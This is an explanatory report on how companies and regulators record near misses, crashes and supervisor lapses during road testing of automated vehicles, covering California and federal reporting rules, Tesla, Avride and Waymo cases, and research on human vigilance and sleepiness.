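The time to collision is lowest, at 1.16 seconds, when the van is travelling at about 9.3 m/s. A trigger set at 1.5 seconds would record the event, but one set at 1 second would not, even though the van stopped barely a car's length from a pedestrian.

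A reviewer next checks that the event is real, merges the tag and the trigger into one entry, and watches the cabin video to see where the supervisor was looking. The reviewer then assigns a severity label. This event ranks low by outcome, because there was no contact, but near the top by potential. A counterfactual simulation, which replays the event without the takeover, might show the van hitting the pedestrian at 30 mph.

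Finally, the event goes to the engineers who can fix the fault. If the ADS never detected the pedestrian, the event goes to the perception team. If the ADS detected her but predicted that she would stop, it goes to the prediction team. If the ADS commanded braking and the brakes did not respond, the fault is in the vehicle. The test drivers' managers may also need to see the event, for example if the supervisor braked late because the instructions were to trust the ADS until then. In that case, a database that allows only one cause per event would lose either the technical fault or the problem with the instructions.

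California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has a tagging scheme that companies must use to report some of their failures. The DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 testing rules, requires the date, time and coordinates of each failure and a description of its causes that a non-technical reader can understand. The categories include software and hardware issues, the actions of other road users, weather, road or traffic conditions, construction and loss of communication. Unlike Uber's tablet, the scheme has no label for a critical event. The required items also leave out how close anyone came to harm and how quickly the supervisor responded, although the DMV can ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the failure.

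### What each record misses

Supervisors can tag only the failures they notice. If a van drifts over the centre line while its supervisor is looking at a shop window, the supervisor won't tag it, so the tags are least complete for failures that happen during lapses in attention. Supervisors also differ in what they think is worth reporting, and one who expects punishment may report nothing.

Triggers don't depend on anyone's attention, but they catch only the kinds of event their designers anticipated. A hard-braking trigger, for example, misses a van that passes half a metre from a pedestrian at a steady speed. Lowering the braking threshold catches more events but also flags many ordinary stops, which reviewers then have to sort through. A close-pass trigger works only if the ADS detected the pedestrian. Engineers can get round this by reprocessing the recording with slower, more accurate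 software, which can use later frames to work out what was there earlier. If the software finds a pedestrian that the ADS missed, it has identified an autonomy failure without anyone having to notice it at the time.

Cabin video can reveal a supervisor's lapses only if someone watches it. Uber had such video but made little use of it before the Tempe crash. A company that watches video only after a tag or a trigger will learn how supervisors behave around those events but little about the long stretches between them. It can also review randomly chosen segments to sample those stretches. If reviewers watch 300 ten-minute segments and find no unnoticed failure, the statistical "rule of three" gives an upper limit of about 3/300, or one segment in a hundred, with 95% confidence. That takes 50 hours of viewing and still does not rule out a rate as high as one unnoticed failure per 17 hours of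 driving. Gaze is also an imperfect sign of attention, since a person can face the road while thinking about something else.

Comparing two sources gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose supervisors tag *n*₁ failures, reprocessing finds *n*₂, and *m* appear in both lists. If the two methods work independently, the total number of failures is about:

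*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If the supervisor tags 60 failures, reprocessing finds 50 and 30 are in both lists, the estimated total is 100. The two lists together contain 80 failures, so both methods missed about 20. The true number is probably higher because the methods are not fully independent. Both the supervisor and the software can detect a pedestrian in plain view at noon more easily than one in a dark coat at night.

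### How Tesla sorts its clips

Former employees have described in unusual detail how Tesla handles triage when it reviews its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD needs constant supervision, but its supervisors are mostly car owners, not trained test staff. In May 2026 Reuters published interviews with one former engineer and nine former data labelers, who annotated video from these cars. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions.

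Hundreds of labelers in Utah mark examples of good and bad driving and pass problems to engineers. A separate team in Palo Alto dealt with near misses involving pedestrians. One source said colleagues called it the "trauma team". Its members had special permission to view the clips, although some clips reached other teams by accident. Two employees described drivers taking over at the last second after FSD failed to recognise people in crosswalks. Two others recalled cars nearly hitting children.

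Giving pedestrian near misses to a dedicated team makes sense because they are rare but important, upsetting to watch, and would compete with thousands of clumsy lane changes in a general queue. But it also meant that hardly anyone else could see the pattern. Labelers saw only the clips that managers assigned to them, so they could not tell individually whether a failure was common.

According to four of the former employees, Tesla often started new projects in response to news reports or social media posts. One followed a video in which sunlight reflected off a passenger's watch and blinded a camera, and another concerned railway crossings. Public complaints are useful because the company does not filter them, but they favour failures that look striking on film. Speeding appeared regularly in the clips, and five employees said people higher up treated it as a low priority.

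Two large screens in the Utah office showed the miles driven between interventions. One former employee said the figure went up and down without steady improvement. It would also have changed for reasons unrelated to the software, because drivers intervene less on motorways and as they come to trust the system.

### Should supervisors wait before taking over?

Business Insider reported in 2024 on Project Rodeo, a Tesla team that tested the company's software on public roads. Test drivers said they were trained to wait as long as possible before intervening.

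There is a case for supervisors waiting longer before they take over, because an early takeover leaves it unclear whether the ADS was about to hit somebody or about to brake. Six of the 30 takeovers that Seegert and colleagues studied were unnecessary, and engineers who treat such events as failures may spend weeks correcting behaviour that was fine. Waiting also shows whether the ADS recovers, and how late and how roughly it does so. Simulation can estimate what would have happened without the takeover, but it relies on models of other people's reactions, and engineers need real events to check those models. If supervisors always intervene early, a programme could end up with a simulator that nobody has tested against close calls, where its accuracy matters most.

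In the van's case, a supervisor who normally responds in one second has only about 0.4 seconds to spare before a collision becomes unavoidable. If the supervisor waits another half second to see whether the ADS will brake, the van hits the pedestrian.

Waiting also improves the data less than it seems to. The supervisor still has to take over eventually, so the most important part of the event, how it would have ended, remains unknown unless the ADS recovers or the van crashes. The pedestrian also has not agreed to take part. Waiting fails Templeton's comparison with an ordinary driver, who does not delay braking to find out what happens. Instructing supervisors to wait would undermine the evidence for the first claim in the van's safety case, because response times measured on a track would no longer describe what supervisors do on the road.

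The argument for waiting is much stronger when nobody is nearby. If the van hesitates at an empty junction or wanders slightly within a wide, empty lane, a supervisor can let it continue for a few seconds at little risk. A programme's instructions could set a minimum distance or time from other people at which the supervisor must act, whatever the ADS seems about to do. Engineers can reproduce the closer cases on a test track with a dummy and let the ADS carry on to the end. The track will not match the street exactly, but that is easier to accept than letting the ADS continue close to people.

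### From disengagements to system failures in California

For years, California's disengagement reports were the main public record of how often test vehicles needed help. The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered deactivations that followed a detected failure of the technology or were needed for safe operation. Companies reported them once a year, and journalists used the totals to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

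Those rankings were flawed, partly because each company decided which takeovers safety had required, so two companies could count similar events differently. Testing in dense city traffic also made a company look worse than testing in a quiet suburb. Companies ranked higher when their supervisors took over less often, even if that was because the supervisors were less careful.

The California DMV proposed replacing its disengagement reports in April 2025, revised its text twice and adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026. The department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters had wanted a measure that left out routine deactivations. According to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the new data focus on system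 failures, hard braking, vehicles that get stuck, collisions and miles driven. Its *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting.

A company testing with supervisors must now report every time a supervisor takes over because of a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", which means a malfunction, in the ADS or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the ADS from driving reliably. The company can no longer leave out such a takeover on the ground that its own simulations predicted no crash.

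The word "malfunction" may also let companies leave out events in which every component of the van worked as designed but the software wrongly expected the pedestrian to wait at the kerb. The DMV lists other road users' actions among the possible causes, which suggests that it wants such events reported. But it also says that the measure excludes precautionary interventions, and a company could classify the van's event as one. Some of the takeovers that Seegert and colleagues called precautionary followed real misbehaviour by the ADS, so this exclusion could leave real failures unreported.

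Companies have a reason to define system failures narrowly, because an application to test without a supervisor must include the past year's system failures and hard-braking events, and the applicant classifies the failures itself. The DMV can ask for more information, but it first has to suspect that something is missing.

The rule for reporting hard braking leaves less room for judgement. A company must report any event in which the automated driving system, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more, decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph). The report includes the type of object that triggered the braking, with an option for "no recognized object", its distance and the closing speed. An outsider with the full report could therefore calculate the time to collision at that moment, which would be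 two seconds for an object 20 metres away and a closing speed of 10 metres per second.

The speed limit is a serious weakness, though, because it excludes many of the slower streets where people walk and cycle, including every street on the van's route. The rule also covers only braking by the ADS, so this record omits events in which the supervisor brakes first.

Companies report less as they move towards commercial service. When nobody is in the driver's seat, there are no supervisor takeovers to report, and the DMV requires a record of immobilised vehicles instead of the system-failure report. The braking reports also end once robotaxis enter commercial service. The DMV can still learn about individual events from the police and the public. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a vehicle appears to break a traffic law, and a credible complaint from the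 public can lead the DMV to ask the company for an explanation.

### What the federal order covers

The main national source is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order that took effect on 16 June 2025 and covers prototypes as well as vehicles on sale. The order applies if the ADS was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a supervisor taking over just before impact does not exempt the crash from reporting.

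A company has five days to report a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployed. For vehicles with an ADS, the same deadline applies if a vehicle was towed away. The earlier version of the rule required some reports within one day, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, the company reports a crash only if its vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved. A crash in which another driver gently bumps a stationary test car from behind may therefore not appear in the data.

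A crash must involve physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury, but the test vehicle itself need not touch anything. If it cuts in front of another driver, who swerves and hits a lamp post, the company has to report the crash because its vehicle contributed, but it has nothing to report if the driver misses the post. The table compares this order with California's two measures for supervised testing.

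| Event | California system-failure report | California braking report | Federal crash report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van's supervisor brakes for a pedestrian the ADS missed, on a 30 mph street | Only if the company treats the miss as a system failure | No | No |
| The ADS brakes hard for nothing on a 45 mph road, and the supervisor lets it continue | No | Yes | No |
| A cyclist swerves around a test vehicle that has not yielded, and nobody takes over | No | No | No |
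| The ADS drifts over the centre line and back, unnoticed | No | No | No |
| A driver swerves away from a test vehicle and badly damages a lamp post | Only after a takeover for a system failure | Only if the ADS also braked hard enough on a fast enough road | Yes, if the ADS was on and contributed |

Crash reports can still reveal a pattern. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the developer Avride after identifying 16 crashes, all with a supervisor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes vehicles that changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic and hit objects partly blocking the lane. In August Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. The company said its incidents per mile had steadily fallen. The federal reports alone can't confirm that, because NHTSA does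 not ask for miles driven.

The 16 crashes probably followed a larger number of near misses in which an Avride vehicle pulled out too assertively and a supervisor or another driver prevented contact. If NHTSA had received reports of these near misses, it might have spotted the problem sooner. It would also have received many reports of harmless events, with more coming from cautious companies than from careless ones.

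Dangerous driving behaviour can persist for a long time without appearing in crash data. Waymo's robotaxis, for example, drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the agency began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. NHTSA can investigate events without a crash, as it did here, but it would not have learned of these through its standing order.

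### In-service monitoring under United Nations rules

The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle regulations has developed a broader approach called in-service monitoring and reporting. A manufacturer collects data on its approved vehicles in everyday use, reports the most serious occurrences quickly and sends the authorities a wider summary at intervals. The European Union adopted a similar system in its 2022 rules for approving automated vehicles. Under those rules, reportable occurrences can include some near misses, such as emergency manoeuvres that prevented a collision.

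These duties begin once an authority has approved a vehicle type. A prototype with a supervisor on board usually operates under a national testing permit or code of practice instead, so the duties would not cover the van's near miss. The definition also excludes near misses in which the vehicle never detects the cyclist, because the vehicle then makes no emergency manoeuvre.

### What outsiders can read

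Even when a company has to report an event, the public may not learn what happened. NHTSA lets companies ask to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. The narrative is the most useful of these for understanding the cause.

A September 2026 report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, shows what a narrative can add. The robotaxi was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane when a car moved into the lane and hit it from behind. The report lacks the exact date, street names, speeds and video, but a reader can tell which vehicle hit the other. If the narrative were blacked out, a reader might still guess from the fields for the robotaxi's damage and its movement before the crash that something had hit it from behind, but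 would not learn that the other car had just moved into its lane.

Tesla withheld every narrative of its robotaxi crashes from the public for most of a year. It was the only company reporting ADS crashes to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. When all 17 narratives appeared in May 2026, Electrek concluded that the ADS had not been at fault in most of the crashes, so Tesla had also been withholding evidence in its favour.

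The narratives also showed who was driving. At least two of the crashes happened in Austin while a remote operator was controlling the car with a safety monitor on board, as Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports, citing TechCrunch. Without the narratives, a researcher could easily have counted both as failures of the ADS. Tesla's later filings include another collision under a remote operator, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

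Tesla still seeks confidentiality elsewhere. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), sent that March, it asked NHTSA to keep marked material confidential in a submission about eight reported incidents. Electrek found that Tesla still redacted the narrative in nearly all of its driver-assistance crash reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. California also lets companies submit a redacted version for public release if they justify the redactions. How much outsiders can learn from the new braking and system-failure reports will therefore depend partly on how strictly the DMV examines those justifications.

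### Why companies keep their records

The twelve employees Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed gave reasons besides fear of embarrassment for not sharing near-miss data. The data is expensive to collect because people have to find the events, label them and decide which ones matter. Those choices can also reveal how a company's machine-learning models work and where the company thinks they are weak. Employees said sharing was politically difficult even between teams in the same company, which is consistent with the restricted access at Tesla.

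Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to sharing data is a lack of incentive. Better software would not help much if companies believe that safety knowledge gives them an edge over their rivals. This secrecy can also put other people at risk, because if one company discovers that its vehicles misread a particular kind of roadworks, another may have to discover the same problem separately on a public road.

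The paper suggests separating the situation from the company's response to it. A company could contribute the layout of a junction and the movements of the people there to a shared virtual test platform without revealing how its own ADS interpreted the scene. Universities could act as intermediaries, and regulators could decide which knowledge must be public, for example where another company would otherwise be likely to repeat the accident. For the van, the shared record might describe a pedestrian who steps out from between two parked cars at a certain speed. A rival could then run the test without learning why the van failed it.

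### What aviation does differently

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the aviation regulator, the FAA, since 1976. NASA's analysts remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database, and they warn the industry about urgent hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

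NASA runs aviation's confidential reporting scheme, which matters because NASA has no power to punish the people who send reports. The reporting rules of California and NHTSA offer test supervisors nothing equivalent. Both place the duty to report on the company, so a supervisor who thinks a programme is ignoring a dangerous pattern has to persuade a manager or go to a regulator or a journalist. A confidential scheme for supervisors could collect the events that are never tagged, including their own lapses. It would need careful design to protect their identities, since so few companies test in any one city that a description of the street might identify the author.

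Such a scheme protects individuals from punishment, but it would not solve the problem that Sandhaus and colleagues describe, which is that companies worry about helping their competitors. A closer model for companies is the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, which the FAA and the aviation industry set up in 2007. Airlines already searched their flight recorder data for events such as overly fast or steep approaches, much as a test programme searches for hard braking. Under the sharing programme, they send data to MITRE, an independent non-profit, which combines the records and looks for hazards across the industry without exposing individual airlines.

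Airlines fly similar aircraft from the same few manufacturers, so a lesson about a difficult approach to an airport is useful to all of them and gives away little. A developer of automated vehicles would give away more by reporting its software's weaknesses, because the software is central to its business. Even in an ideal scheme, the number of voluntary reports depends on people's willingness to write them, so a rise may mean more danger or only more trust. NASA's database is therefore useful for discovering hazards but unreliable for estimating how often they occur.

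## Why supervisors lapse and what reduces the risk

Supervisors lapse in several ways, and a measure that prevents one kind of lapse may not prevent another. For example, an alarm can wake a supervisor who has dozed off, but it won't help one who is watching the road and wrongly expects the ADS to brake.

### Kinds of lapse

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason divided unsafe acts into slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. A slip is an error in carrying out a correct plan, often caused by distraction. A lapse is a failure of memory. A mistake is a wrong plan carried out as intended, and a violation is a deliberate departure from the rules. "Supervisor lapse" is broader than Reason's "lapse", since it covers any failure to watch, notice, decide or act as the test procedure requires.

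| What the supervisor does | Reason's category |
|---|---|
| Glances at a shop window and misses a pedestrian stepping out | Slip |
| Presses the accelerator instead of the brake | Slip |
| Takes over, then forgets that the ADS is still off and lets go of the wheel | Lapse |
| Sees the pedestrian but waits, expecting the ADS to brake | Mistake |
| Swerves into an occupied lane when braking would have been enough | Mistake |
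| Reads messages on a phone | Violation |
| Dozes off | None of them, by itself |

Dozing off is not a violation or a mistake, because nobody plans it or carries it out, but an earlier decision may be either. A supervisor who breaks company rules by hiding that they have hardly slept has committed a violation. A manager who schedules an early shift straight after a late one has made a mistake.

Reviewers can't easily tell from cabin video whether a supervisor who reacted late was daydreaming or had seen a pedestrian and trusted the ADS to respond.

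One kind of lapse can also lead to another. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes how people whose vigilance has declined become more prone to distraction and drowsiness, and are likely to turn to something unrelated to driving. A supervisor who breaks the rules by picking up a phone may be doing so after an hour in which nothing happened, and a phone ban alone does not relieve that boredom.

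### Lapses when the ADS makes no error

A supervisor lapse counts as an incident even if the ADS drives perfectly throughout. While the supervisor isn't watching, the test vehicle lacks its main protection against an autonomy failure, and whether one occurs in those seconds is largely luck.

Suppose the imaginary delivery van averages 20 mph and its ADS fails once every 1,000 miles, or every 50 hours. Its supervisor sometimes looks away for too long, and these lapses add up to three minutes an hour, or 5% of the drive. Over 1,000 hours the ADS will fail about 20 times, on average once while the supervisor is looking away. By then the supervisor will have spent about 50 hours looking away, nearly all of it without consequences, and will have learned from experience that looking away is safe.

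If the company records every supervisor lapse, including those that don't coincide with a failure, it can see the problem in the first week. Otherwise it will have about one case to learn from, and that case may be a crash.

### Why a better system can be more dangerous to test

Unhandled failures, or crash-prone events, occur *p/d* times per mile, where *d* is the number of miles per autonomy failure and *p* is the share of failures the supervisor doesn't handle. The table compares two versions of an ADS, with invented figures:

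| | Early version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per autonomy failure | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of failures the supervisor doesn't handle | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Miles per crash-prone event | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

The improved version fails a tenth as often, but its supervisor misses 20 times as large a share of the failures, so it is twice as dangerous to test. To make testing safer than it was with the early version, the company would have to keep the supervisor's miss rate below 1 in 100, which is hard when failures are rare. At 20 mph, a supervisor working 40 hours a week would see the early version fail roughly once a week and the improved version fail about once every three months.

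Koopman and Osyk divide an ADS's development into five regions, according to how often it fails:

1. The ADS fails dangerously so often that nobody should be testing it on public roads.
2. It fails fairly often but mostly works. The supervisor expects trouble soon and tends to stay alert, so the main risks are a poor response and eventual fatigue.
3. It fails infrequently. The supervisor loses focus, but failures are still common enough to make the testing too dangerous.
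4. It fails very infrequently and usually detects the problem itself, early enough to alert the supervisor. Even a fairly disengaged person can then cope.
5. It essentially never fails, and the supervisor is there in case that belief turns out to be wrong.

Koopman and Osyk expect supervisors to become less reliable at each step. The danger peaks when failures are infrequent, a stage they call the "valley of degraded supervision". They argue that a company should make its supervision stricter as failures go from fairly common to infrequent, even though it might be tempted to relax supervision as the software matures.

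Their curves are hypothetical, one for programmes with attentive supervisors and a lower one for programmes with less attentive supervisors. On the lower curve, the test vehicle is less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver for part of its development. The shape is plausible, but the curves don't show how many miles between failures correspond to that period. To find out, a company would have to measure its own supervisors' miss rate with each major release.

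### How attention falls during a drive

People who watch for rare events get worse at detecting them over time, an effect known as the vigilance decrement. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed faint signals late in a watch. According to McWilliams and Ward's *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review of research on partly automated driving, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes.

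In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton looked for the same effect in a driving simulator. Participants spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated car, watching the road for hazards the automation might miss. By the end they were detecting 30% fewer hazards than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and reacting more slowly. Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019) reports that in a follow-up study, responses to hazards fell by as much as 21% over 40 minutes.

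These percentages may not apply to road testing. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so participants have less reason to concentrate than a supervisor on a real street. But participants also knew that their task was to spot hazards, and some hazards appeared within the 40 minutes, while a test supervisor can go for weeks without one that matters.

Researchers differ about what makes the work hard. Greenlee and colleagues' participants described the monitoring as demanding and stressful. McWilliams and Ward emphasise that people have too little to do, and cite studies in which drivers reported a lower workload after supervising than after driving. This affects the remedy, because a worn-out supervisor needs rest, while one with too little to do may need a more active job. Both accounts may be partly right. McWilliams and Ward explain that staying focused on an undemanding task takes effort, so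 a supervisor can be bored and worn out at once.

### Sleepiness

In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (2021), a NASA-led team, Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues, tested whether supervising brings out tiredness that people hadn't noticed. In random order, 59 people completed two simulated drives of about 48 minutes each. They drove in one, and in the other they kept their hands on the wheel and monitored a self-driving car. The team counted slow rolling eye movements, a sign that someone is starting to fall asleep. After each drive, participants took a five-minute reaction test, in which any response slower than half a second counted as a lapse of attention.

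| Study | Slow eye movements, driving | Slow eye movements, supervising | Slow reactions after driving | Slow reactions after supervising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 5.0 | 14.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Repeat of the first study | 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Same drives with music | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

All figures are averages per person. The same people did both drives, so differences between people in how tired they generally were can't explain the gap. They followed their usual routines and slept about six hours a night, as many working people do.

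Music seems to have helped with the reaction test but didn't stop people from drifting towards sleep. The music group had different people in it, so the study can't show exactly how much difference the music made. It also doesn't show how well a sleepy supervisor would respond to a real failure, because participants never had to take over.

### Watching the obstacle and still hitting it

A supervisor who is awake and looking in the right direction can still fail. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) showed this in three test-track experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom were test drivers. Each person supervised a car that followed another vehicle almost flawlessly for half an hour at up to 70 km/h. The vehicle in front then swerved to reveal either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag in the lane, about three seconds ahead.

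For 76 of the participants, the test car didn't brake. Twenty-one of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Some had received classroom training on the system's limits about a week earlier, and the car reminded many of them to watch the road or hold the wheel. The reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither they nor the training prevented these crashes.

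The participants had enough time to stop. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 58 metres in three seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond would still have had 29 metres, enough to stop by braking at 6.5 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible on a dry road. The participants could also have steered. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers had not understood that they needed to act, so in Reason's terms most of these crashes look like mistakes rather than slips.

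Knowing that the ADS is unfinished should help a professional supervisor, but half an hour of good driving was enough to mislead the Volvo employees, and a test supervisor may watch the same vehicle brake correctly for thousands of pedestrians. Other studies found milder forms of the problem. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that people in a simulator acted later, and came closer to a collision, when they supervised automation than when they drove. Most had anticipated hazards when driving manually.

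### Studies closer to road testing

Most of this research involves ordinary drivers, but *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which seven people acted as safety drivers in an instrumented electric vehicle in Sydney. An infrared camera tracked which way each person's head was turning, and the vehicle's sensors located nearby pedestrians and cars. The team compared head direction with these locations to estimate which pedestrians and cars the supervisor had looked at.

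At a busy T-junction, the method classified 10 of 25 passes as low attention and 15 as regular. The team reports that attention fell as people became used to the technology and more confident in it. The software grouped the passes by comparing them with one another, so it would have formed a lower group even if everybody had been fairly careful. The result therefore doesn't show that supervisors are inattentive 40% of the time. The camera also tracked heads rather than eyes, and the method considered only objects up to 15 metres ahead, a distance that a vehicle at 30 mph covers in just over a second.

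*Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023) draws on interviews with 26 professional supervisors, who explained how they cope with faulty software and adjust their expectations of it as they gain experience. It concludes that they have to take on risks that build up earlier in the industry, and that the job limits their own development. Interviews can't measure a miss rate, but they suggest one reason why results from the Volvo track might not apply directly to professionals. These supervisors learn how the software tends to fail, so they may know when to distrust it, but that knowledge goes out of date whenever a new release fails in a different way.

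### The Avride crashes

In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating Avride over 16 crashes that all happened with the automated driving system (ADS) driving and an operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), which opened the investigation, lists a fleet of about 200 vehicles in Dallas and Austin. The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. Investigators had watched video of each crash and questioned the software's competence, but they didn't say where the operators were looking or whether the operators tried to intervene.

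The 16 crashes aren't enough to show that the operators weren't paying attention, because the count leaves out any failures they prevented. NHTSA's document has no count of successful takeovers. The operators would have missed about 1% of failures if they had prevented another 1,600, and half if they had prevented another 16.

Avride gave a different explanation when it recalled the software. According to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the vehicle could move into an adjacent lane with little warning, which left the operator "with inadequate time to intervene effectively". Rough arithmetic supports this. If two vehicles are 1.5 metres apart and one drifts towards the other at a metre per second, they touch after 1.5 seconds. An attentive supervisor might need all of that time to recognise the movement and respond. Such failures would contradict the third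 claim in Koopman and Osyk's safety case, that people can supervise the kinds of failure the ADS produces.

The explanation doesn't cover every crash. Some Avride vehicles failed to slow for stopped or slow-moving vehicles ahead, and others hit stationary objects partly blocking the lane. A supervisor can often see these hazards several seconds in advance. The operators may have been inattentive, or they may have been watching and expected the vehicle to brake, as the Volvo drivers did. Only the cabin video and the operators' accounts could help determine which happened.

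### Takeovers that go wrong

Taking over can also contribute to a crash. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, presented NHTSA's analysis of crashes reported between July 2021 and June 2025 in which the ADS had been on at some point in the last 30 seconds. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, it compared how often the test vehicle was the one that struck the other:

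| Who was in control | Sideswipes | Test vehicle struck the other |
|---|---|---|
| ADS, with no supervisor on board | 242 | 8 (3%) |
| ADS, with a supervisor on board | 30 | 1 (3%) |
| Supervisor, after deliberately switching the ADS off | 24 | 8 (33%) |

Supervisors may sometimes swerve away from one danger and into a vehicle alongside. Drills can reduce such mistakes, for example by teaching supervisors to brake unless they know the next lane is clear. But supervisors also take over because something is already going wrong. If the ADS was about to steer into another car and the supervisor grabbed the wheel too late, the crash would count in the last row even though the takeover was right. The figures also leave out the sideswipes that takeovers prevented. Espeland calls the figures descriptive statistics that support no claims about safety.

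A sensible takeover can fail to prevent contact. In one reported crash, a test vehicle stopped in a car park because another vehicle was backing out. When it kept coming, the operator took control and reversed, but the other vehicle still hit the front of the test vehicle.

### Asleep in San Francisco

In November 2025 a passenger posted a video of a Tesla supervisor apparently asleep in the driver's seat during a ride in San Francisco. Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi ‘safety driver’ caught sleeping on video* (2025) quotes the passenger, who said the man fell asleep at least three times and the car's attention alarm woke him each time. Another user reported a similar ride and thought it was the same supervisor.

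The alarm woke the supervisor, but Electrek points out that the system is also supposed to detect drowsiness and warn the driver before their head drops. A more basic weakness is that the ride continued after the first and second alarms. If Tesla had received the alarm in real time, someone could have told him to pull over. The passenger reported the ride to Tesla and offered the videos, but said that more than a week passed without a reply.

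Nobody reported a crash or an error by the car on that ride, so it would not appear in a record of collisions or system failures. But three times during the ride, nobody was supervising the car while it carried a passenger.

### Collisions under remote operators

The *p/d* relation doesn't cover Tesla's collisions under remote operators, because the ADS wasn't driving. A programme that allows remote driving has to add the risk from it to the estimate separately. That risk depends on how often remote operators drive and how often they make errors.

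Unlike a person in the driver's seat, remote operators see the street through cameras, can't feel the car move, and have to brake and steer with a delay. With a half-second delay, a car at 10 mph travels more than two metres before the operator's braking takes effect. The person on board may not be able to make up for these disadvantages. As of November 2025, Tesla's monitors in Austin usually sat in the front passenger seat with a finger on a stop button, according to Electrek. They could stop the car but not steer it. They might also hesitate because they assume the remote operator has seen the obstacle.

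Waymo avoids remote steering errors by not letting its remote assistants drive. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes a team that can help the ADS, which continues to make every driving decision. Assistants can still give the ADS wrong information, as happened with the stopped school bus in Austin.

Outsiders know little about how often companies rely on these staff. In March 2026 US senator Edward Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. He had questioned the companies and described them as "deeply opaque about [their] reliance on human operators".

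### Attention cameras

Attention cameras are most useful against dozing, phone use and long glances away from the road. Victor and colleagues' reminders kept people looking ahead, and the alarm in San Francisco woke a sleeping supervisor. Neither result shows that cameras prevent crashes. The Volvo experiments show that cameras alone can't be enough, because 21 people hit the object they were looking at, and a camera would have registered them as attentive.

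Gerling Konrad and colleagues' approach could make cameras more informative by checking whether a supervisor looked at the pedestrian and not merely at the road. They suggest that a low score could trigger a warning or reduce what the vehicle does on its own. But the method relies on the vehicle's sensors to detect the pedestrian. The supervisor matters most when the ADS misses her, and in that case the attention system may be unable to check whether the supervisor looked at her.

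The company also has to decide what happens after an alarm. It could end the drive after a single alarm for closed eyes, and have a manager review repeated long glances. Supervisors will have reason to defeat a camera if they expect the company to use it mainly for discipline.

### Shift limits and breaks

A limit on hours can reduce sleepiness, but it doesn't address the early decline in vigilance. If most of that decline happens in the first 15 minutes, a two-hour stint has the same problem as a four-hour one. The company could have two people swap roles every 15 or 20 minutes, or ask supervisors to drive manually between stretches of automation. Manual driving gives them something active to do, although the experiments described here didn't test whether it restores attention.

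Flynn-Evans and colleagues' results suggest that companies should attend at least as much to what happens before a shift as to what happens during it. Their participants became sleepy within 48 minutes, even after an ordinary night's sleep of about six hours. In the repeat study, those who usually slept less had more slow eye movements while supervising. A company can schedule shifts so that people have time to sleep. It can also let tired supervisors withdraw without losing pay, which removes a financial reason to hide their tiredness.

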